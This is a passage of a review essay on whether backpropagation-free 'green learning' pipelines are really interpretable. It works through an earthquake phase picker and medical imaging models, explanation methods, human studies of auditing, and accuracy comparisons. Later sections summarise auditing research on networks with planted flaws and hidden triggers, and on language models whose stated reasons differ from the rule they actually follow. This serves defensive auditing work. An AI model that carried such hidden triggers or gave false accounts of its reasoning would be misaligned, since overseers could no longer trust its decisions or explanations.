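An inspector could draw these weights as a pattern that is quiet at first and then loud. Max pooling prevents this in the image pipelines, but the earthquake model has no pooling between its filters and its generated features. Features that include the window energy are an exception, because computing energy involves squaring. Drawing the weights would help with tracing, though none of the paper's figures shows such a pattern.

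Boosted trees turn the features into a score for each position. An inspector can look up which leaf the window reaches in every tree and add the leaf values. But the model has six sets of trees, for P and S waves at three resolutions, and 381,000 parameters in total, so the list of leaves would be long. The list also wouldn't show which property of the shaking mattered most, and finding that out takes a further method.

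The score is also easy to misread. The paper calls it a probability, but the designers trained the trees to predict how close the arrival is to the centre of the window. At this resolution, the target is 1 if the arrival is within three samples of the centre. Elsewhere in the window it is

$$y = \frac{\min(L, R)}{\max(L, R)}$$

where $L$ and $R$ are the distances from the arrival to the two ends of the window. An arrival eight samples after the centre is 24 samples from one end and 8 from the other, so the target is one third. A score of 0.33 can therefore mean that the wave arrives about 1.3 seconds away, not that there is a one-in-three chance of it arriving now.

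The remaining steps are much easier to follow. The scores for all 375 positions form a trace, and the program picks the first peak above 95% of the highest value. If the highest peak is 0.90, for example, it would pick an earlier peak of 0.86. Suppose it picks position 120, which is 19.2 seconds into the recording. This is position 240 in the 750-sample version, where the program repeats the procedure but searches only positions 200 to 280. If it picks 243, it then searches positions 446 to 526 in the 1,500-sample version. A final pick of 488 puts the arrival at 19.52 seconds. For S waves, the program also sets every score before the P pick to zero.

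An inspector can compare the three picks to find the resolution at which a mistake began. The two finer searches reach 3.2 and then 1.6 seconds in either direction, so they can't correct a first pick that is more than 4.8 seconds off. A late P pick may explain a wrong S pick. The inspector can trace these errors without knowing what any Saab response means.

Finally, a detector decides whether the recording contains an earthquake. Its 13 inputs are the time and score of the P and S picks at each resolution, plus the gap between the final two picks. Its trees have at most two levels of thresholds. Because every input is understandable, a person can notice that the detector receives each pick's position within the minute, even though whether an earthquake happened doesn't depend on when the recording started. If most earthquake recordings in the training data start a similar time before the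 P wave, the detector could rely on that timing, which would fail on continuous data. The designers tested the model only on recordings already cut to one minute, and they describe continuous data as the next step.

### What the designers measured

They compared the model with EQTransformer, a deep network from 2020, on more than 120,000 test recordings. They counted a pick as correct if it fell within half a second of the labelled arrival. Precision is the share of picks that are correct, recall is the share of arrivals that a model finds, and F1 combines the two.

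| | GreenPhase | EQTransformer |
|---|---|---|
| Earthquake detection, F1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| P waves, precision / recall | 0.96 / 0.99 | 0.99 / 0.99 |
| P waves, F1 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| S waves, precision / recall | 0.93 / 0.99 | 0.99 / 0.96 |
| S waves, F1 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Parameters | 381,000 | 377,000 |
| Operations per recording | 22 million | 129 million |
| Energy for the whole test set | 48.6 Wh | 61.1 Wh |

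The two models have similar F1 scores but differ more in precision. About 4% of the green model's P picks and 7% of its S picks are wrong, compared with 1% for EQTransformer, so an inspector would have more mistakes to trace. EQTransformer's scores come from its original paper, and the green model's designers didn't rerun it. The two models have about the same number of parameters, so size doesn't make the green one easier to trace.

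It does need nearly six times fewer operations, though the USC Media Communications Lab's summary says about ten. It uses only about 20% less energy on the test set, and the measurements come from different machines. The designers estimate that training uses about 40 times less energy, again with different hardware. When trained on 60,000 recordings instead of 1.2 million, the model needs only 93,000 parameters, and F1 falls by just 0.01 for each kind of wave.

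The paper reports no test of traceability, such as whether a seismologist can find the cause of a wrong pick. It does show that features rank in nearly the same order on training and validation data, at least for the P-wave model at the coarsest resolution. So the selection isn't an accident of the sample, but people may still not understand the selected features.

### Simple trees on complicated features

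Lipton argued that a simple model built on heavily engineered inputs may be no easier to understand than a deep network. The processing only moves the complexity from the model into its inputs. His argument applies to generated features.

Wu, Shieh and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction of PD-L1 and CD68 in Clear Cell Renal Cell Carcinoma*, give an unusually clear example. They used CT scans of 78 patients with kidney tumours to predict whether a tumour contained many macrophages, a kind of immune cell. Doctors normally learn this from a tissue sample. The team began with 1,708 standard measurements of brightness and texture. Removing near-duplicates left 1,230 to 1,250, depending on which patients they held out for testing. They combined these into ten generated features and gave only those ten to the boosted trees.

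The final model has only ten inputs, fewer than 500 trees and at most three levels of thresholds, but each input combines well over a hundred measurements. Wu and colleagues grouped these measurements by their rank on the feature test, whether or not they describe anything similar. With a stride of five, for example, the first group contains the features ranked 1, 6, 11 and so on. A radiologist who knows what each texture measurement means would still struggle to say what their sum means.

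The ten-feature version had an AUC of 0.85 (AUC is the chance that the model scores a random positive patient above a random negative one). A version that also gave the trees selected original measurements, 200 to 310 inputs in total, scored 0.84. With only 22 positive patients, the uncertainty is far larger than this difference (the 95% interval for the first version is 0.76 to 0.93). The designers could therefore have kept some thresholds on named measurements without a clear loss of accuracy.

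The earthquake model's generated features are easier to understand, since an inspector can plot most of them as patterns over time, but this doesn't make the sum of all its trees easier to follow.

### Explaining the trees afterwards

One common way to summarise a decision made by boosted trees is with Shapley values, which divide the prediction among the trees' inputs. As Lin and Fukuyama (2026), in *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis*, explain, the values satisfy

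$$\phi_1 + \phi_2 + \dots + \phi_p = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X')]$$

Here $f(x)$ is the prediction for one case, $\mathbb{E}[f(X')]$ is the average prediction over the training data, and $\phi_i$ is the share credited to input $i$. This share is the average change in the expected prediction when input $i$ is revealed, taken over every possible order of revealing the inputs.

Suppose a model gives a score of 1 if the shaking is both sudden and strong, and 0 otherwise. Each property occurs independently in half of the windows, so the average score is 0.25. For a window with both properties, revealing that the shaking is sudden raises the expected score from 0.25 to 0.5, and then revealing that it is strong raises it to 1. In the other order the increases swap, so each property's average share is $(0.25 + 0.5)/2 = 0.375$. The shares add up to 0.75, the difference between this window's score and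 the average.

A different model might start at −0.5 and add 0.75 for each property. This window's score, the average score and the two shares would all be the same. But if the shaking is strong but not sudden, the first model's score is 0 and the second's is 0.25. So Shapley values always add up, but they don't show how the inputs work together or what would change the decision.

A fast algorithm can compute these values for trees, while Lin and Fukuyama describe the calculation for neural networks as tedious. The method isn't restricted to trees, though. On simulated data with ten inputs, only two of which mattered much, the values identified those two for a single decision tree, for boosted trees and for a neural network.

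In a green-learning pipeline, the fast algorithm attributes the trees' output to the features they receive. For an earthquake pick, it might show that the twelfth generated feature contributed 0.2. Attributing the pick to the original samples would require applying a slower general method to the whole pipeline, and that method would also work on EQTransformer.

Logic-based explanations offer a stronger guarantee. *Reliable XAI Explanations in Sudden Cardiac Death Prediction for Chagas Cardiomyopathy* (Chagas, Viana and colleagues, 2026) applies them to boosted trees that predict sudden death in patients with heart damage from a parasitic infection. The method rewrites every path through every tree as an if-then formula, then lets one input at a time take any value. The input stays in the explanation only if a program called a solver can find values that change the prediction.

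Chagas and colleagues illustrate the formulas with a small tree that uses age and income. It gives −2 to people under 25 and 3 to people aged 25 to 29. For people aged 30 or over, it gives 1 if income is below 50,000 and −1 otherwise. A positive score means "yes". A 27-year-old gets "yes" whatever their income, so the explanation is "age is 27". A 40-year-old who earns 40,000 also gets "yes", but changing either input could reverse the answer, so the explanation includes both.

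Anyone who shares the listed values always gets the same prediction, and no listed value is redundant. Chagas and colleagues contrast this with popular heuristic methods, which can give the same explanation for two cases with opposite predictions. But a reader can't tell from "age is 27" that any age from 25 to 29 would give the same prediction. And if either of two inputs is enough on its own, the explanation includes only one of them, depending on which the method lets vary first.

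The features in a green-learning pipeline can't vary independently, because neighbouring filters overlap and the generated features are sums of other features. A solver that treats them as independent will check combinations that no waveform could produce, so the explanation may list more features than necessary. The method accepts weighted sums, so one could include the formulas for the filters and most generated features. The explanation could then list the waveform samples that guarantee a score above some level. This would be a good use of explicit formulas, although the solver might be slow on a model of this size. The earthquake model's designers don't attempt it.

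Both methods are post-hoc explanations, which green learning was supposed to make unnecessary. The logic-based method is exact, so it avoids Rudin's objection to explanations that only imitate a model. But it is most useful when people can already understand the inputs, as in the work of Chagas and colleagues, whose inputs include age, sex and heart rate.

### Explanations meant for doctors

Among green-learning papers, those on medicine most often promise that transparency will build trust. Kao, Yang and colleagues (2026) make the strongest such claim in *Interpretable and backpropagation-free Green Learning for efficient multi-task echocardiographic segmentation and classification*. Their model uses heart ultrasound videos to outline the left ventricle and sort patients into three levels of pumping function. They write that "features constitute the explanation" and that the model's interpretability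 is not a post-hoc approximation.

To support this, they show response maps for one filter from the first stage and one from the fourth. The first closely resembles a standard edge detector and follows the border of the heart wall. They interpret the second as measuring how the image changes between the heart's full and contracted states. Both readings are plausible, but they cover only two of the model's 1,232 filters. The classifier, which uses boosted trees, also combines 3,697 numbers that summarise filter responses over the whole image or parts of it, rather than the maps themselves.

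Kao and colleagues also removed whole stages. The classifier was right 94.3% of the time with all four stages, 91.4% with only the last and 83.8% with only the first. These results show which stages matter across patients, but not why the model put a particular patient in a category. The evidence may also be weaker than it looks, because the test seems to have used 105 videos rather than the 1,288 the paper describes. All the classification accuracies in the paper match whole numbers of correct answers out of 105 (99/105 is 94.3%). If the test did use 105 videos, the classifier beat the best deep network, at 93.3%, by one video.

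The paper argues that a person can systematically investigate the cause when the model makes a mistake, but it doesn't work through an example. It's also unclear which calculation that person would have to follow, because the introduction describes the models that outline the ventricle as least-squares formulas, which one could trace by reading the weights, while the methods section describes them as boosted trees.

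The papers on prostate cancer detection make similar claims. Magoulianitis, Yang and colleagues (2024) call their method for finding the cancer on MRI scans "transparent" in the title of *PCa-RadHop*. According to the USC Media Communications Lab, the method reached an AUC of 0.807 on 1,000 patients in a public challenge. AUC measures how well the method ranks patients, but it doesn't show whether a radiologist can follow how the method reached a decision. *RadHop-Net* (2025) describes a two-stage pipeline in which a small convolutional network corrects the first stage's errors and reduces false alarms, so an account of the first stage alone would not explain the final result.

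Neither Kao and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues report testing whether an explanation helped clinicians. Both teams had access to clinicians, since each includes people from radiology departments and Wu's also includes pathologists. Kao and colleagues acknowledge that only prospective clinical trials can establish whether their system is useful in practice.

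## Whether people inspect and audit such models better

Other researchers have tested readable models on people, and the results depend a lot on what the person is trying to do.

A design that helps people with one inspection task may not help with others. With a model that estimates apartment prices, for example, a seller may want to predict how the estimate would change with a second bathroom, while a buyer wants to notice when the estimate for one apartment is badly wrong. An auditor looks for flaws in what the model has learned, such as pricing apartments by the brand of camera used for the listing photos. A regulator may only need to check that the model in use is the one in the documentation.

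### Apartment prices in New York

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated what apartments on Manhattan's Upper West Side had sold for, with help from a linear formula. One version used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, at \$350,000 per bathroom and \$1,000 per square foot, and the other added six features. Some participants saw the coefficients (the "clear" model) and others saw only the predicted price (the "black box"). With one exception, the researchers chose test apartments for which both versions gave the same rounded price, so any difference in behaviour came from how the model was presented.

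In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then worked through twelve more. A comparison group had no model. For each of the twelve apartments, everyone else guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate. People who saw the clear two-feature formula guessed its predictions most accurately. But they followed the model's predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature black box, although most people would have done better by copying the model.

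The last two apartments were included to test whether people would follow a bad estimate. One had three bathrooms but only one bedroom, in 726 square feet, and the formula added \$700,000 for the two extra bathrooms. People who could see the coefficients stayed closer to this inflated price than people who couldn't. The other, a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, was the exception mentioned above. Here too, people who saw a clear model made worse estimates than those with a black box, and people with no model did better than either group. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices scaled down to typical American levels, had similar results.

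The researchers suspected that the coefficients drew attention away from the apartment. In the third experiment, 1,000 people gave their own estimates for all twelve apartments before they saw the model, and the clear model no longer did any harm. In the fourth, with 800 people, some participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The harm practically disappeared for them but returned for the participants who saw no warning.

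So transparency doesn't have to make people worse at catching mistakes, but showing them more of a model can. In the first two experiments, people found the output of the clear eight-feature formula the hardest to predict, even compared with the versions that had no visible coefficients. A one-pass pipeline that ends in hundreds of trees would give people far more to look at than eight coefficients.

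Kuo and Madni cite this study, together with Rudin's paper, as questioning the use of black boxes for high-stakes decisions. The citation is odd because, although Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues mention such worries in their introduction, they found no case in their experiments where the clear model helped people catch a large mistake, and several where it hindered them.

There is a better argument for transparency in the same paper. The researchers could design the traps because they had read the formula and noticed that it paid too much for bathrooms. They point out that this would have been harder with a black box. Reading the coefficients helped people who were looking for a weakness and had time to think, but not lay people who were pricing one apartment after another. (The experiments tested only lay people, on one kind of task, so experts might behave differently.)

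### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested four ways of explaining image classifiers with 950 participants. GradCAM, a post-hoc method, highlights the parts of a photograph that most influenced an ordinary network's output. The other three come from networks designed to be interpretable. BagNet adds up evidence from small regions of the image. ProtoPNet compares regions with typical patches from the training photographs, and ProtoTree arranges such comparisons in a decision tree.

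In one task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In another, they saw explanations for four possible answers and tried to pick the correct answer. The class names were hidden so that participants had to rely on the explanations. The table gives results for photographs of birds. The last column covers only photographs that the model classified correctly, and guessing would score 25%.

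| Method | Correct predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Correct answer picked from four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

People accepted more than half of the wrong predictions with every method. ProtoPNet and BagNet helped somewhat, since people using them accepted correct predictions 18 to 20 percentage points more often than wrong ones, compared with 5 points for GradCAM. But GradCAM helped people most when they had to pick the correct answer from four options, although they picked it only 26.4% of the time when the model was wrong. The more readable designs, ProtoPNet and BagNet, therefore had no consistent advantage.

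BagNet's decision rule is simple, but people have trouble using it to predict the model's output. BagNet chooses the class whose heatmap adds up to the most evidence, so a person shown four heatmaps can work out its prediction by finding the reddest one. Participants managed this only about half the time, even on photographs that BagNet had classified correctly, apparently because the maps look so alike.

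ProtoTree is closer to green learning, because it ends in a tree. The full tree has 511 decision nodes, which overwhelmed people in a pilot, so Kim and colleagues showed a much simpler version. Participants answered 86.5% of questions about a simple example tree correctly. But when they looked for the first step in ProtoTree's decision path that they disagreed with, they judged its predictions correctly only 52.8% of the time, about the same as guessing. They understood how a tree works but couldn't judge ProtoTree's individual steps, because their judgments of which patches look alike had almost no correlation (0.06) with the similarity the model computed. A person following a threshold on a generated feature through a boosted tree would have a similar problem.

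*HIVE*'s evaluation of the two prototype models may be too harsh. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that *HIVE* hid the prototypes' activation values and sorted the prototypes by class, which isn't how such models classify an image. The 2023 paper also describes people's fine-grained ratings of vague qualities as unreliable.

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) tested concept bottleneck models, whose intermediate values have names. They asked 12 doctors with expertise in dermatology to diagnose skin conditions from ten photographs each, with help from a model that was right about seven of the ten. The doctors could see and correct the signs the model predicted, such as "plaque" and "scale". Another 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played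 blackjack with a model that predicted the value of the cards and recommended a move.

Readable concepts made people agree with the model more often but didn't significantly improve their accuracy, and some of the added trust was misplaced. Only seven of the 12 doctors changed any concept, and 14 of their 93 changes altered the model's diagnosis. Twelve doctors are too few to rule out a modest benefit, but the result fits with those of Kim and colleagues. It is also a problem for Kuo and Madni, who want logical reasoning in order to gain people's trust, because people can trust a model more without getting better at noticing when it is wrong.

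### Flaws that nobody has warned about

An auditor looking for shortcuts that a network has learned usually doesn't know in advance what they are. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied this problem by training networks on images with planted shortcuts. These included a striped pattern, a blurred background and a hospital's tag, which they pasted onto every hand X-ray in the pre-puberty group, one of five bone-age groups. They counted a network as flawed if adding the tag to other X-rays changed its answer to pre-puberty more than 85% of the time.

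They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier. The median rating for a flawed model was 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of three kinds of explanation, so the explanations made people more cautious but didn't lead them to reject the model. When the explanation was a ranking of influential training images, the median for a sound model was also 3.

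Warning participants about possible shortcuts helped only with the method that measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept the user supplies, where the median for the flawed model fell to 2. This method can't find a shortcut that nobody has thought of. Heatmaps often highlighted the tag even in networks that ignored it. None of the methods dealt reliably with the blurred background. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues for a different way of scoring explanations, under which some post-hoc methods may detect unknown shortcuts.

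People inspect and audit models better when they can recognise the parts. Furby and colleagues describe earlier work in which participants looked at a model's named concepts and chose which ones to remove after the data had changed. Removing the concepts they chose worked better than removing concepts at random and only slightly worse than retraining. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) similarly has users mark concepts or image patches that look irrelevant to the task. A person can cross out "snow" in a model that is supposed to recognise wolves, but would have to find out what "the seventh filter applied to the second filter's responses" detects before deciding whether to remove it.

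An auditor who finds a flaw by looking inside a model might have found it by asking questions alone. *Pando* (2026) plants decision rules in language models to measure how much looking inside helps beyond questioning. It assumes that the auditor already has a transcript of the model's answers and any explanation the model gives in words, and proves a limit on how much another method can improve the auditor's predictions for new inputs. If questions alone yield an adequate description of the rule, reading the internals can't improve on it. The internals matter most when the model's explanation is false, for example when it bases a decision on one setting and gives another as the reason.

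### Language models that read weights

In two experiments from November 2026, Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 5.5 audited a network using only its weights and a short description, with no tools and no way to run the network. Both experiments followed a report by Takehi and colleagues that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could read and edit small networks directly.

In *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2026) trained networks to screen requests for radiotherapy plans. Each request consists of eight numbers, such as the planned dose and the highest dose allowed to the spinal cord. The network should pass a request to a physicist if the request breaks any of four rules. Most of the networks had just 433 parameters.

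The researchers planted three kinds of flaw through the training data. In some networks, one rule was never broken on its own during training, so the network learned to rely on another rule instead. In others, the threshold for the spinal cord was wrong by 3 gray, the unit of radiation dose. The third kind was a hidden trigger: the network ignored a missing structure when the tumour-region volume fell within a narrow range. The table compares three ways of checking the networks. In the second, Claude could send up to 150 test requests but couldn't see the weights. In the third, a program compared the network's decisions with the written rules on about 400,000 requests.

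| | Reading the weights | Up to 150 test requests | Comparison with the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden rules found | 12 of 12 | 4 of 4 | 12 of 12 |
| Shifted thresholds found | 3 of 3 | 1 of 1 | 3 of 3 |
| Triggers found | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Healthy networks cleared | 2 of 3 | 1 of 1 | 3 of 3 |
| Time | minutes to tens of minutes per network | 2 to 3 minutes per network | under a second for all |

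The shifted thresholds show what reading weights involved. Some units in the first layer compare the lowest dose to the spinal cord that is achievable with the dose the request allows. Such a unit switches on when the shortfall, in gray, exceeds

$$-\frac{10\,b}{w}$$

where $w$ is its weight on the achievable dose and $b$ its constant term. If $w$ is 2 and $b$ is −0.5, it switches on at 2.5 gray, although the rule applies as soon as there is any shortfall. Claude did this calculation and reported a shift of about 3 gray. The hidden rules were also visible in the first layer, because a network that ignores a rule puts little weight on that rule's inputs. Simple statistics, which the researchers chose knowing the types of flaw, found all of these flaws too.

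Claude was much less reliable at deciding that nothing was wrong, which limits its use for approving models. Across the main experiment and a pilot, it cleared only two of five healthy networks without being pushed for an answer. It wrongly reported a flaw in one of the others, and its "repair" made 2,018 correct decisions wrong. In the pilot, it also missed an unintended flaw in all four networks that had it.

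Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, tested Claude on larger image classifiers, with about 125,000 parameters. Claude correctly recognised networks trained on CIFAR-10. It found that the last layer's weights divide the ten outputs into a group of four, which are the vehicles, and a group of six, which are the animals. But when Ahmed moved the vehicles to other positions in the list of outputs, Claude found the new group of four and still named the outputs in the usual CIFAR-10 order. It interpreted nine pairs of classes, all incorrectly.

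Claude made similar mistakes with less famous datasets. It identified networks for fast-food photographs as CIFAR-10 networks. It also mistook a satellite-image classifier with 99.57% accuracy for an animal classifier, and labelled the output for trees "frog". The feature behind that guess did respond to green, so Claude had read part of the calculation correctly but filled in the meaning from memory.

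According to Claude's own accounts, it read the first and last layers closely and sampled the middle, in one case 7 of 77 channels and in another 10 to 18 of 78 hidden units. Sampling led it to a wrong conclusion at least once. After looking at ten hidden units of a cats-and-dogs network, it concluded that the evidence was strongest at the top of the picture, where it expected heads and ears, but over all 78 units the evidence was strongest in the second of four rows. These are mostly single runs, and Ahmed never asked Claude to calculate an output from a specific image, so the results don't show what it could do with more time or a calculator.

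Both experiments used networks trained by backpropagation and showed that an auditor can find some flaws in them by reading individual weights, but that meaning is harder to recover from the middle layers. No human checked whether Claude's written accounts of the radiotherapy networks were easy to follow.

### What follows for one-pass pipelines

Kuo, Manimaran, Kao, Wu and their respective colleagues, and *GreenPhase*, report no experiment in which anyone inspected a green-learning pipeline to predict its output, catch its mistakes or find a planted flaw. An independent audit may exist elsewhere, but without one to draw on, we have to use evidence from other models as a guide.

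The apartment experiments give little reason to expect that people could predict a one-pass pipeline's output. People predicted a model's output well when it used two familiar features, and badly when it had eight visible coefficients. A one-pass pipeline generates more features than that, and they are less familiar than an apartment's number of bathrooms.

One-pass pipelines might help people notice wrong outputs by flagging unusual inputs, though their designers don't emphasise this benefit. The warning about unusual apartments worked because it directed people's attention to the input. A Saab filter bank could provide a similar warning, since it reconstructs ordinary patches well from the filters it keeps but may reconstruct strange ones badly. A doctor could then look again at any scan with a large reconstruction error. Developers can add a separate detector for unusual inputs to any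 network, so this would be more a convenience than a unique advantage.

For learned shortcuts, the feature test offers a place to start. Suppose that a pipeline has to sort X-rays into five equally common age groups, and every X-ray in the youngest group carries a hospital tag. The entropy of the groups is $\log_2 5$, or 2.32 bits. A feature that responds only to the tag separates one group perfectly and leaves the other four mixed, so it scores

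$$0.2 \times 0 + 0.8 \times \log_2 4 = 1.6 \text{ bits}$$

A score that good from one small corner of the image should make an auditor suspicious. The background blur might also show up, because blurring weakens the responses of filters for fine detail. But a legitimate feature that separates the two youngest groups from the rest would score even better, at 1.35 bits, so the auditor can't recognise the shortcut from its score. Someone still has to plot where the feature responds and realise that it is responding to a tag.

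Computing the weights by formula clearly helps only with the regulator's task, because an inspector can recompute the filters and confirm that they came from the declared data. For any model, a checksum (a short number computed from the whole file) can show whether the file in use matches the file on record. Neither check guarantees that the model behaves as documented on the hospital's computer. Some of the networks that Claude had repaired worked at normal precision, but in a 16-bit number format their scores overflowed and the networks sent every request to automated planning.

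The designers' claim wouldn't be difficult to test directly. Kim and colleagues paid only \$70 for one of their studies with 50 people, though skilled auditors would cost more. Researchers could plant the hospital tag in a one-pass pipeline and in a network trained by backpropagation, and prepare a clean copy of each. Some auditors would get a model with its full documentation, and others could only send it test images. The researchers would count how many tags each group found and how many clean models it wrongly rejected.

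## How accurate models are without end-to-end training

A fair comparison of interpretability requires two models that do the job about equally well. A readable model can replace an opaque one only if it does the same work, and Rudin's proposal on high-stakes decisions sets the same condition. A more accurate model also leaves fewer mistakes to explain. On the 10,000 test digits of MNIST, a model with 97.2% accuracy makes 280 mistakes, while one with 99.1% makes 90.

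### LeNet-5 fitted in three ways

Kuo and colleagues (2018) compared the one-pass LeNet-5 with the same architecture trained by backpropagation. They also built a hybrid that keeps the one-pass convolutional filters but trains the last three layers by backpropagation. For the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, they enlarged the network from 6 and 16 filters to 32 and 64.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
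| One-pass | 97.2% | 62% |
| Hybrid | 98.4% | 64% |
| Backpropagation | 99.9% | 68% |

The hybrid shows roughly where the accuracy goes. It differs from the one-pass network only in the decision layers, so fitting those by least squares costs 1.2 points on MNIST and 2 on CIFAR-10. The remaining 1.5 and 4 points come from the filters, which Kuo and colleagues computed without labels. (The split might look different if they had also tried the opposite hybrid, with trained filters and least-squares decision layers.)

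The 99.9% is hard to believe, because it would mean only ten errors in 10,000 digits. A year later, Chen and Kuo reported 99.04% for LeNet-5 trained by backpropagation. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2019) reported 99.1% in *Ensembles of Feedforward-Designed Convolutional Neural Networks*. Outside Kuo's group, Duan, Yu and colleagues (2020) measured 99.24% (an error of 0.76%) in *On Kernel Method–Based Connectionist Models and Supervised Deep Learning Without Backpropagation*. The 99.9% may be an accuracy on the training images, or a mistake.

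The correction changes the conclusion for MNIST. With 99.1% as the reference, the filters cost 0.7 points, less than the 1.2 points lost in the decision layers. On CIFAR-10 the filters still account for most of the loss, since both later papers from the group put LeNet-5 at about 68.7%. (Duan and colleagues got only 63.6% there, but they kept the original, smaller network.)

Knowing how the filters were derived didn't make the network robust. DeepFool attacks aimed at each design cut the accuracy of both to 2% on MNIST and about 15% on CIFAR-10.

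### How PixelHop caught up with LeNet-5

Kuo's group then stopped using the LeNet-5 architecture and achieved higher accuracy than LeNet-5. PixelHop+ is a larger version of PixelHop that summarises each block of responses by its maximum and minimum as well as its average. Chen and Kuo report these test accuracies, in percent.

| | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, backpropagation | 99.04 | 91.08 | 68.72 |
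| LeNet-5, one-pass | 97.52 | 86.90 | 62.13 |
| PixelHop | 98.90 | 91.30 | 71.37 |
| PixelHop+ | 99.09 | 91.68 | 72.66 |

The lead on MNIST amounts to five more digits classified correctly, while the lead on CIFAR-10 is almost four percentage points. Deeper filters contribute less to the CIFAR-10 lead than one might expect. Using the features of one stage at a time, Chen and Kuo got accuracies of 52.3%, 67.9%, 69.1% and 67.9% on CIFAR-10, so the fourth stage did worse than the third. PixelHop does better than any single stage because its classifier uses the features of all four together.

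PixelHop's accuracy also depends on its classifier, a support vector machine with a radial kernel, which scores a new image by its similarity to many stored training images. When Chen and Kuo replaced it with a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, accuracy on Fashion-MNIST fell from 91.30% to 89.31%, below that of LeNet-5. Part of PixelHop's advantage over LeNet-5 therefore comes from a classifier that nobody could follow by hand.

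PixelHop's clearest strength is learning from few examples. With 1/128 of the training images, fewer than 500, it beat LeNet-5 by 1.3 points on MNIST and 13.4 points on Fashion-MNIST. Chen and Kuo suggest this is because the Saab filters settle quickly. PixelHop could be useful in medicine, where labelled scans are often scarce.

Before PixelHop, the group had already improved accuracy by combining models. Chen and colleagues fitted four versions of the one-pass LeNet-5 with different filter sizes. Their individual accuracies on CIFAR-10 ranged from 63.7% to 65.9%, and their combined accuracy was 69.9%. Adding versions that used other colour spaces or other subsets of the features raised this to 74.2%. They then fitted a second ensemble for hard images, those on which the first ensemble had low confidence and its members predicted different classes, and reached 76.2% on CIFAR-10 and 99.3%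 on MNIST.

"Hard" turns out to describe most of CIFAR-10. The first ensemble was right on 98.2% of the easy test images and 66.2% of the hard ones. If $e$ is the share of easy images, then

$$98.2\,e + 66.2\,(1-e) = 74.2$$

which gives $e = 0.25$, so three quarters of the photographs went to the second ensemble.

Chen and colleagues compare these ensembles with a single network trained by backpropagation. They acknowledge that backpropagation-trained networks could also be combined by voting, but argue that one-pass networks take much less computation to train in large numbers. Voting makes the result harder to trace, because an inspector has to follow every member of the ensemble, then the support vector machine that combines their outputs, and for hard images a second ensemble.

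*E-PixelHop* adds complexity that is easier to understand. It first separates colour into two uncorrelated channels, which hold about 98.5% of the energy, and predicts a class at every position in every stage. It then smooths these predictions to make them more consistent between neighbouring positions, and merges them into ten probabilities for the image. The average accuracy of this first round across the ten classes is 73.7%. It correctly classifies only 54.7% of cats and mislabels another 15.3% as dogs. A second round then chooses between the two most likely classes, using a classifier trained only on those two.

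An inspector can see whether a mistake arose in the first round or in the second, which chooses between the top two classes, such as cat and dog. The first round also sets a limit on accuracy that anyone can check, because the second round can't correctly classify an image whose true class isn't among those two.

The USC Media Communications Lab has continued to add parallel parts to its pipelines. On an undated page, it describes a pipeline for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST that runs four versions of *PixelHop++* with different kinds of pooling. A single classifier uses 350 features from each version, generated by the least-squares normal transform, along with selected raw features. The lab reports an improvement but gives no figure.

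### Bringing labels into the filters

The USC Media Communications Lab concedes that green learning's performance is "not as strong as that of deep learning". Its newer remedy addresses the part that cost most on CIFAR-10 in 2018, the filters. It computes them by linear discriminant analysis, which uses the labels. In the standard method, the program looks for the direction $\mathbf{w}$ with the largest ratio

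$$J(\mathbf{w}) = \frac{\mathbf{w}^{\top} S_b\, \mathbf{w}}{\mathbf{w}^{\top} S_w\, \mathbf{w}}$$

where $S_b$ measures how far apart the class averages are and $S_w$ how much the patches vary within each class.

Suppose that patches from photographs of cats and dogs vary in two ways. Left-right contrast has a variance of 9 and averages 0 for both animals. Top-bottom contrast averages 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a variance of 0.25 within each class, so its total variance is $1 + 0.25 = 1.25$. Principal component analysis ranks left-right contrast first because its variance is larger, even though it doesn't help distinguish cats from dogs. Discriminant analysis ranks top-bottom contrast first because its ratio of between-class to within-class variance is $1/0.25 = 4$, compared with $0/9 = 0$ for left-right contrast.

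The idea is older than green learning. *PCANet* included a variant with discriminant filters in 2014, as well as one with random filters that needed no training data. *Deep Residual Compensation Convolutional Network without Backpropagation* (2023) also uses discriminant filters, and describes a compromise. Individual patches have no labels of their own, so each patch takes the label of its whole image, and the same patch of grass can count as "dog" in one image and "cat" in another. *E-PixelHop* has this problem when it classifies single positions, and notes that backgrounds shared by several classes make the predictions less confident.

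Using labels to compute the filters weakens two of the arguments that Kuo and colleagues' 2018 design supported. The first was that several tasks could share the same filters, but discriminant filters computed to separate cats from dogs may be of little use for estimating depth. The second was that a filter can't have learned a shortcut that depends on the labels. If every X-ray in one age group carries a hospital tag, discriminant analysis can produce a filter that detects the tag because it is associated with that group, much as backpropagation can.

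The filters do keep an exact definition, and an inspector can still recompute them, though the check now requires the labels as well:

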